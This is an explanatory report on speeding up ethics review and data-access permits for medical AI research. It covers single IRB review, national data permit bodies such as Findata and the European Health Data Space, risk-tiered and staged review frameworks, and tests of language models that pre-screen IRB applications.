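The reviewing IRB takes less than two weeks to add a hospital, but the preparation beforehand takes more than three months. The hospital's research office accounts for a median of only 17 of those days, and the lead team's preparation of the application for 16. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that local researchers spend much of the remaining time working out their own hospital's procedures. Experience seems to help, since the Trial Innovation Network's preparation time fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial of a children's medical device in which the first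 institution needed 11 months for approval under a reliance agreement, while later ones averaged one month.

Some hospitals also repeat the ethics review that they were meant to hand over to a central board. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2022 workshop of research officials. Participants said that most hospitals still require an internal application, and that some of these are almost as demanding as a full IRB review. Hospitals need to know what research they are hosting and whether they have the staff and equipment for it, but they can check this without deciding again whether the study is ethical.

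Single review also adds work for the lead research team, which has to collect documents from every hospital and pass questions back and forth, often without training or money for the job. Workshop participants thought this could take more effort than it saved for low-risk studies, which most institutions' IRBs approve in under two weeks. Research on existing records is often low-risk. Johnson and colleagues suggest requiring single review only for larger studies, such as those with at least five sites instead of two.

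The reviewing IRB takes on work that many hospitals used to share. In *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli and McKenna, 2023), one research manager said that single review had taken three full-time staff away from other duties. Another described a low-risk study with 50 sites, where any amendment might mean changing 50 consent forms. An AI project with a consent waiver would at least have no consent forms to change.

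Sites can sign reliance agreements quickly when a study is waiting for them. StrokeNet, an American network for stroke trials, set up a central IRB in Cincinnati, and in 2014 its first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days to sign. When the network replaced its agreements in 2022 and 2023, the sites took over 100 days on average, according to Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*. Many of the network's contact details were out of date, and nobody was in a hurry because the old agreements were still in force. None of them lapsed before it was replaced, so the longer wait may not have delayed any research.

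StrokeNet also found unnecessary work in its own process. In a sample from ten sites, 29 of the 48 changes that its IRB approved concerned only local staff. StrokeNet now leaves most checks of local staff changes to the sites.

Review time can depend more on the local institution than on the kind of agreement it uses. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) examined 85 sites in one study. Local sign-off was 129 days faster on average at Midwestern sites than at Southern ones. Sites using the standard SMART IRB agreement had the longest median times, but the agreement may not be the reason, because major research universities were generally slower to get the central IRB's approval and may have been more likely to use the agreement.

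Contract negotiations also delay research, and single review does not shorten them. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up American trials, lists budget and contract negotiations among the main obstacles to starting a trial. Agreeing on a budget alone can take from two weeks to several months. An AI project that only reads records has no treatment costs to negotiate, but it may need a data use agreement with each hospital. If agreements with ten hospitals take six months, cutting ethics review from 20 days to 12 will not let the project start sooner, as long as the team can do both at once.

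### The FDA's proposed rule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American trials of drugs and medical devices, doesn't yet appear to require single review. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed requiring it for the multi-site studies the agency regulates. In June 2026 HHS promised "significant IRB reform", but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that a single-IRB requirement for industry trials would still need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, described most of the HHS announcements as proposals and other non-binding steps.

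In August the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), which works with the FDA, listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance. The list covers government initiatives and plans, so the entry probably refers to a rule that the FDA intends to finish.

The 2022 proposal would mainly affect AI tools that companies test on patients, though it would leave out device studies that face only the FDA's abbreviated requirements. It would do little for a team training a model on old records.

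### One permit for the data

A team with a single ethics decision may still need permission from every organisation that holds the records, as the Portuguese vaccine researchers did. Some countries are trying to centralise this step too.

Finland created a national permit authority, Findata, under a 2019 law. A team that wants to combine records from several public bodies sends one application to Findata, which decides whether to grant it, collects and links the records, and provides them in a secure data environment. A team that needs records from only one public body can usually apply to that body directly. Findata has three months to decide on a complete application and can take another three if the case is difficult. It charges for the decision and for the time its staff spend preparing the data, and the secure environment costs extra, so a project that links many registries can be expensive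 for a small university team.

The European Health Data Space will require a similar system across the European Union. Each country must have at least one *health data access body* to issue permits. The regulation, adopted in 2025, sets these time limits:

| Step | Normal limit | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 3 months |
| The data holder supplies the records | 3 months | 3 months |
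| The access body makes them available to researchers | 2 months | A longer period, if the body specifies one |

A project could therefore take eight months without anyone missing a deadline, or 14 months if the first two steps each took the full extension. This is no faster than the six to twelve months that Maher and colleagues estimated for Irish maternity records. A deadline would still help teams that now wait without knowing when they will get an answer.

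Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genomic data, from March 2031. The regulation explicitly allows researchers to use records to train and test AI. It also bans some harmful uses, such as using people's data to set worse insurance terms for them.

A team that needs records from several countries will be able to submit one application, but each country's access body will still decide whether to grant access to its own data. It may accept another country's permit but doesn't have to. As with American reliance agreements, much of the benefit will depend on whether these bodies trust each other's decisions.

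Britain's version is the Health Data Research Service, which the government and the charity Wellcome announced in April 2025 with up to £600 million in funding. It is meant to give researchers a single point of access to national health data, and was originally planned to open by the end of 2026. It is too new to have a record on speed. A likely obstacle is that a central service can't guarantee access to GP records without the cooperation of the practices that control them.

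Centralising permission also puts every project in the same queue. Suppose a national office receives 50 applications a month but has enough staff to decide only 45. After two years it would have a backlog of 120 applications, and a new applicant would wait an extra 2.7 months. When hospitals decide separately, an overloaded review office delays only the projects that need that hospital's records.

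### Local knowledge and shared mistakes

A distant committee may not know things that a local one would. Johnson and colleagues' IRBs reviewed several trials that compared a new treatment with usual care, and often found out by accident that usual care, and therefore the risk of joining the trial, differed between hospitals. Participants in the 2022 workshop worried that a central IRB could approve something that breaks a state law nobody had told it about.

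Records research depends less on local treatment but still needs local knowledge. A hospital's staff might know that its doctors type patients' names into a field meant only for test results, or that a factory accident would make a dozen patients easy to recognise. A central committee would see neither problem in the study plan. Staff who work with the records are more likely to notice such problems than the hospital's ethics committee, so the reviewing committee should ask those staff directly.

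When fewer committees review a study, there are also fewer chances to notice a mistake. An official told Corneli and McKenna that one IRB out of 14 would sometimes spot a risk the others had missed, and the warning would then spread to the other sites. Suppose each committee has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If their judgements were independent, the chance that at least one of 14 would notice it would be 99%. The real figure would be lower, because committees with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

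Adding committees also makes a bad demand more likely. If each of the 14 had a 10% chance of making a harmful or pointless demand, there would be a 77% chance of at least one. In the veterans' study, 12 of the 43 committees asked for changes that would have made the study riskier. One committee that understands AI and data security could easily protect patients better than 14 without that knowledge.

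When a central body makes a mistake, it affects everyone. UK Biobank's failure to check downloads put all its volunteers' data at risk and eventually stopped every project on its platform. The same mistake at a single hospital would have caused a much smaller leak and shutdown.

A short local check could keep some of the benefit of extra reviewers. In the European brain injury study, Britain and the Netherlands combined central approval with a limited local review, mainly of whether each hospital could carry out the study. Their centres waited a median of 104 days, only six days more than centres in countries with no local review, though the countries also differ in other ways. One British centre waited 535 days, so a local check also needs a deadline. Hospitals could have ten working days to report facts about their own patients, records or laws, with no power to reopen the rest of the decision.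 If a hospital found a flaw that might affect the others, the central committee could warn every site.

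## Matching the depth of review to the risk

A single committee for ten hospitals must still decide how closely to review each study. A study that counts tumours in old scans can do far less harm than a trial of an AI system that shows surgeons where to cut, yet both could go to the full committee. Risk-tiered review gives low-risk studies a quicker check, which leaves reviewers more time for riskier ones. But a risky study placed in a light tier by mistake gets less scrutiny than it would if the full committee reviewed every study.

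### The American tiers

An American IRB office can sort a study by asking five questions in order:

1. Is it research? If not, it doesn't need IRB review.
2. Will the researchers interact with living people or use identifiable information about them? If not, the study has no human subjects and doesn't need review.
3. Does an exemption apply? If so, the study avoids ordinary review, though a few exemptions require a *limited* review of the privacy protections.
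4. Is the risk minimal, and is this kind of study on the federal list for *expedited* review? If so, one experienced member can approve it.
5. If not, the full committee reviews it.

AI projects that only use existing records rarely reach the full IRB, according to *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS. SACHRP thought the exemptions could cover much AI research. It expected most of the rest to carry minimal risk, qualify for expedited review and get a consent waiver. Limited review is uncommon too, because for stored records it applies only to exemptions that depend on patients' broad consent.

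These review tiers do not always match the risk. The exemption for existing records depends on where the records came from, what form they take and which privacy law covers them, not on how much a leak could hurt someone. A hospital team may therefore be exempt when it reads identifiable psychiatric notes, because HIPAA covers its work, while a team outside HIPAA may need expedited review to read identifiable notes about sprained ankles.

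The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) instead has reviewers ask about the AI system's risks before they consider an exemption, and it sends any study with more than minimal risk to the full committee. The MRCT Center, a research policy centre linked to Harvard, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs commercial IRBs. Asking about risk first makes more sense for protecting patients, though it is stricter than the Common Rule requires.

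A team that considers only the Common Rule could skip a review that the FDA's rules require. Under the Common Rule, a team that tests a cancer model on de-identified images has no human subjects. But the FDA's definition of a human subject can include people whose de-identified data help to test a medical device, as Tamiko Eto, then a research director at the Mayo Clinic, points out in *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eto concludes that such studies can't use the Common Rule's exemption for existing records.

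### Lighter review in Britain and France

Britain has fewer tiers. A study limited to records from ordinary care doesn't need review by a research ethics committee if the researchers can't identify the patients. Studies that do need it can use *proportionate review* if they raise no material ethical issues. A small sub-committee then reviews the application, usually by correspondence, and aims to decide within 21 days. British committees took a median of about 28 days for all studies in 2025, so proportionate review would save a typical study only about a week.

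France relies more on the researchers' declaration. Its data protection regulator, the CNIL, publishes *reference methodologies*, which are standard conditions for common kinds of research. One of them, MR-004, covers studies that reuse existing health data. An organisation declares once that it will follow the conditions and can then start each study that meets them without asking the CNIL again. It must still tell patients about the reuse, collect no more data than it needs and list the study in a public register. A study that departs from the conditions needs an opinion from a scientific and ethical committee, and then individual authorisation.

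The French approach removes most of the wait for standard projects, and researchers can see in advance from the published conditions what counts as standard. But the organisation decides for itself whether its study meets the conditions, so the regulator may learn of a mistake only after researchers have used the data.

### How much time the lighter tiers save

The available figures mostly compare different kinds of studies. In New South Wales in 2012, low-risk studies took 45 days less than the overall average. But simple studies would probably have got through a full committee faster than average too, so the gap overstates the time saved by the lighter tier. A better test would compare similar studies reviewed before and after a rule moved that kind of study to a lighter tier.

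Sorting also takes time. Suppose, hypothetically, that an IRB gets 100 applications, and that a full review takes ten hours and an expedited one takes four. Moving 40 applications to expedited review saves 240 hours. If staff spend an hour sorting each application, the net saving is 140 hours, enough to give each of the 60 studies that still need full review about two hours and 20 minutes more. The saving could disappear if the expedited reviewer's time is expensive, as Sugarman's survey of American medical centres found.

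It is also unclear how many studies end up in the wrong tier. Larson's intensive care study and the veterans' study show that hospitals can put the same project in different tiers, so some hospitals must have chosen the wrong one. To count the mistakes, an independent panel would have to re-sort a random sample of studies without seeing the original decisions.

### Review that follows the model's development

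An AI model can start as a harmless experiment on old records and end up influencing treatment, so its risk changes during the project. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing a project in three stages. Before the first stage, the team states what the system is for, which patients it is meant for, where staff will use it and which decisions it must not make. In one example, the team says that a tool for marking the edges of tumours is for surgeons planning operations on adults, and rules out using it on children or in emergencies. The committee can then tell when a later request goes beyond the original plan.

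The MRCT Center uses the same stages, but its questions differ somewhat:

| Stage | Eto and colleagues | MRCT Center |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: the model learns from existing data | Do the data represent the intended patients? Is the scientific reasoning sound? | On what terms did someone collect the data? Could combining datasets identify people? |
| Translation: people check the results but don't act on them | How accurate is the model for each group? What keeps its results out of patients' care? | Is the intended use clear? How will the team measure false alarms and missed cases? |
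| Deployment: the results can affect people | Can staff overrule the model? What would make the team stop the study, and how would it switch the model off? | Who checks the results before anyone acts on them? If the model keeps learning, what change would require a new review? |

Eto and colleagues also want committees to watch what researchers claim. A team that has only trained a model on old scans shouldn't write that the model helps doctors diagnose cancer, because nobody has tested that yet.

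Some of this goes further than other reviewers think necessary. Huang, the Emory reviewer, regards a model's errors as mainly a scientific matter if its results never affect participants, and wants extra AI review only when AI adds a risk that ordinary review doesn't cover. That approach is faster, but the cost algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients went wrong when its designers chose what it should predict, and asking about that choice would have taken little time. A short check of the model's target and training data seems worthwhile even when a study uses only old records, provided someone on the committee can judge the answers.

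The evidence for the stages is mostly favourable feedback. Between October 2024 and November 2025, Eto and colleagues presented the framework at more than 28 institutions and conferences, often asking audiences to discuss invented cases, and revised it in response to comments. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it and that reviewers feel more confident. They don't report whether reviews became faster, whether reviewers chose the right tier or whether patients were safer.

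*Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) proposed extra questions about AI for ethics committees in the US veterans' health system. Eto and colleagues similarly object that the pilot of this rival proposal measured reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found the assessment, but did not show that the questions changed any decisions. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Eto and colleagues' own framework.

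The MRCT Center's framework reports no test either. Its three stages come from an earlier paper by Eto, who was also on its task force, so its agreement with Eto and colleagues isn't independent support. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls the stages an "emerging gold standard", but that phrase reflects their popularity more than the evidence for them.

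The University of Washington has used a version based on both frameworks since August 2025. Its IRB reviews one stage at a time, and the team must submit a new application or a change to the existing one before moving on. The first two stages usually qualify for expedited review, while the third is more likely to need the full committee. At Mount Sinai's median times, two expedited reviews and one full review would take a total of 165 days, though a change to an approved study may take less time than a new application. Reviewing in stages therefore helps most when many projects stop early, because their teams don't have to prepare the later applications.

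The stages also account for only one kind of risk, the effect on patients' care. Training on old records ranks lowest because no patient's treatment depends on the results, but that may be when a team handles the most data. Foresight, trained on the records of about 57 million people, would have counted as discovery, while a trial in which 50 patients' doctors see a model's advice counts as deployment, although it exposes far fewer records. A committee could avoid this by rating the data and the effect on care separately, then reviewing each part as closely as its rating requires.

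### One model in several tiers

Suppose a hospital team wants to detect bleeding in the brain and trains a model on 50,000 old scans. The level of review depends on what the team does with the scans and the model:

| What the team does | Likely American route under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| Trains the model on de-identified scans | No IRB review |
| Links the scans to ambulance records, using patients' names | An exemption if HIPAA covers the work, otherwise usually expedited review |
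| Runs the model silently on new patients' scans | Usually expedited review, unless an exemption applies |
| Shows the results to doctors | Often full review |
| Publishes a model trained only on de-identified scans | No IRB review |

The first row applies only if the scans really are de-identified. Huang warns that reviewers may ask how a team confirmed this, especially for MRI images or when software removed the identifiers. The University of Washington might also require review for a similar project on its own medical data. The FDA's rules could apply once the team starts testing the model as a medical device.

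Linking a second dataset can bring a project within the IRB's remit even if neither dataset identifies anyone by itself. For example, a scan may be linked to an ambulance record that gives the time and place of a road accident, and a local newspaper report naming the injured person would then reveal whose scan it is. The team could avoid much of this risk by asking a data manager outside the project to link the records and replace the exact time and place with a month and a region. The project might then still be outside the IRB's remit.

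Eto and colleagues give an example similar to the silent test, in which researchers compare a heart and chest ultrasound model's output with a radiologist's assessment and keep the results on a research server. Their guidance for this stage is slightly unclear for a live test, because they allow the model to run alongside normal care without influencing it but also say that testing should be separate from live patient data. Copying each new scan to a research server would probably satisfy both conditions.

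The committee must also decide what to do if the silent model finds a bleed that the radiologist missed. The patient could die if the finding is ignored, but telling the doctor means the model has affected care. The team could ask a radiologist outside the study to check such disagreements quickly and call the ward about any obvious mistake. The approval should cover this from the start, so that nobody has to choose between following the study plan and helping a patient.

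Once doctors see the results, a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment, and a missed bleed could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have looked again. An American committee may then also have to judge the model's risk as a medical device. The FDA exempts some diagnostic tests from its rules on investigational devices if, among other conditions, an established method confirms the result before anyone acts on it. Eto gives the example of a model that predicts pregnancy one week after conception, which fails this condition because no urine test could confirm the result that early. A radiologist can confirm a bleed, but Eto says that putting the results in patients' medical records rules out the exemption anyway.

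If the training scans were de-identified, publishing the model doesn't make the project human subjects research under the Common Rule. A committee that never sees the project can't ask for a memorisation test before the model is published, after which anyone could try to extract patients' data from it. A model trained on identifiable scans would usually need the expert check that Huang recommends before release, but it would be a smaller concern if it stayed on a secure hospital server.

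Other technical choices can matter less than they appear to. Huang considers an outside AI service low-risk if the data are credibly de-identified and the results don't affect anyone's care. For identifiable data, the institution must have approved that particular service. Several hospitals can train a model together without raising the risk level if only securely combined updates leave each site. A model that keeps learning from new scans needs closer attention, since the version doctors use may behave differently from the one the committee approved.

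### When identifiability decides the tier

SACHRP's main criticism was that American rules sort records research by whether someone can readily identify the patients. Combining datasets can make patients identifiable later, and patients can't easily avoid having records because doctors create them as part of care. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". Its objection to the exemptions was that regulators had written them before large datasets and AI were common, not that they were simply wrong.

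AI can also reveal private facts without naming anyone. A model might infer a pregnancy or a mental illness that a patient never disclosed. SACHRP asked whether researchers could effectively create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rules for identifiable people. It urged HHS to re-examine what "identifiable" means and to ask whether patients would still consider identifiability a sensible limit on their protection.

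The limit is hard to replace. The MRCT Center suggests that committees also ask whether records are "linkable", meaning that someone could connect them to a person. But many detailed medical records are linkable with enough outside information. If every project using such records needed full review, the tiers would no longer save time, and committees would have less time for the projects most likely to cause harm.

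In the re-identification experiments, the risk varied with how much the attacker knew, whether the data included free text and whether people had published similar facts about themselves. These factors may be a more useful way to sort projects for review. A table of broad age groups inside a secure data environment could get a light check, while a copy of doctors' notes going to a company would get a closer one, even if both counted as de-identified. Data holders already collect most of the information needed for this when they consider access, so an ethics committee could reuse it.

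SACHRP also noted that stronger technical protections are complex and can make data less useful. It doubted that researchers would adopt them unless a regulatory interpretation required it. Review tiers could instead provide an incentive by offering quicker review to teams that use differential privacy or agree never to export their models.

### Waivers for synthetic records

*Nature* reported in September 2025 that some medical research centres waive their usual ethics review for studies of synthetic records. This is reasonable if the records describe invented patients and reveal nothing about real ones. A student could then try out a model without waiting weeks for a committee.

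But the team that makes the synthetic records needs real ones to train the generator, so the waiver should cover only the people who use the finished dataset, and only if that dataset has passed the privacy tests described earlier.

A dataset can also protect privacy and still be misleading. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard warn of "synthetic trust", an unwarranted confidence in models trained on artificial records that don't reflect real patients. If a generator leaves out unusual cases to protect those patients' privacy, a model may never learn to recognise such cases. This isn't a strong reason to review every experiment on synthetic records, but the waiver should end before anyone uses the model to guide care. The team would first have to test it on real patients' data.

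### Researchers who describe their own risk

In every system described here, the researchers who want a quick answer supply much of the information used to sort their projects. A team may mistakenly think its data are de-identified because it has removed the names. Another may call its work discovery while already planning to show the results to doctors. Eto and colleagues criticise the veterans' questions for relying on researchers to confirm that their own work meets principles such as fairness, but a committee using Eto and colleagues' stages also has to rely on what the team says about its plans.

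Asking applicants for facts works better than asking them to rate their project's risk. Huang tells applicants to state which model they will use, where it runs, which data enter it and who will see the results. A researcher can sincerely tick "low risk" without having thought about publication, but is less likely to overlook it when answering "Who will receive the trained model?" A false answer to that question is also easier to challenge later than a wrong rating.

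Random audits would catch some of the remaining mistakes without delaying everyone. Suppose an IRB audits 100 exempt projects and finds that ten belonged in a higher tier. The true error rate would probably be between about 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to show that the sorting needs work. The auditors should look at what the teams did as well as at their applications, because a project can start in the right tier and later change enough to need a higher one. They should also count low-risk projects that got full review, or staff could avoid criticism by sending everything to the full committee.

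### AI tools that read applications

Software could help by checking applications before a person reads them. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could extract important information from Japanese research documents, running each task ten times. GPT-4o described the research aims and background fully correctly in eight runs and partly correctly in the other two, while the older GPT-4 was fully correct in only three. Both models got the study design and the risks and benefits right every time.

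GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs when it had detailed instructions, but with ordinary instructions it listed between three and eight, including lower costs and the protection of personal information. An inflated list of benefits could make a study's risks look easier to justify. The model also shortened "trastuzumab BS", a near-copy of a cancer drug, to "trastuzumab", the name of the original. A tired reviewer might miss the change, which could matter if the two products are supported by different evidence.

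One person judged the results, and Fukataki and colleagues didn't compare them with a committee's assessment. Both models are well out of date, so a current one would probably make fewer such errors. But the pilot didn't test whether a model can decide if a study's risks are acceptable, which is much harder than extracting the study's design.

Another tool is more relevant to medical AI. It checks consent forms from old clinical trials to see whether researchers may reuse the data. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* reports that GPT-4.1 averaged about 80% to 82% accuracy, depending on how much text it received at once. If approval depended on five answers and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 36% of the time. Missing a sentence that bans commercial use is worse than flagging a harmless one, because a person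 can check a flagged form and correct the mistake.

Some products aimed at researchers appear to be much weaker. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* describes preliminary results from Kwon and colleagues, who examined 42 AI applications meant to help with ethics paperwork. Only four had been trained specifically for the task, and one of those was trained on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, which research it usually reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

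A tool that chose the tier would need a stricter test than average accuracy. If 100 of every 1,000 applications need full review, a tool that sent everything to the lightest tier would be right 90% of the time but miss all 100 risky studies. A second tool might send 200 applications to the full committee, including 99 of the 100 that need it. It would be right 89.8% of the time, slightly less often than the first, but would miss only one risky study.

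Past committee decisions are an imperfect standard for judging tools that assign applications to review tiers, because committees often disagree about the same study. An expert panel could decide the correct tier for a set of test applications, some with deliberately hidden risks, and measure how many dangerous ones each tool missed. Until a tool passes such a test, it would be more useful for spotting gaps in applications, such as a plan that doesn't say who will receive the model. The research team could fill the gap the same day instead of waiting weeks for the committee to ask.
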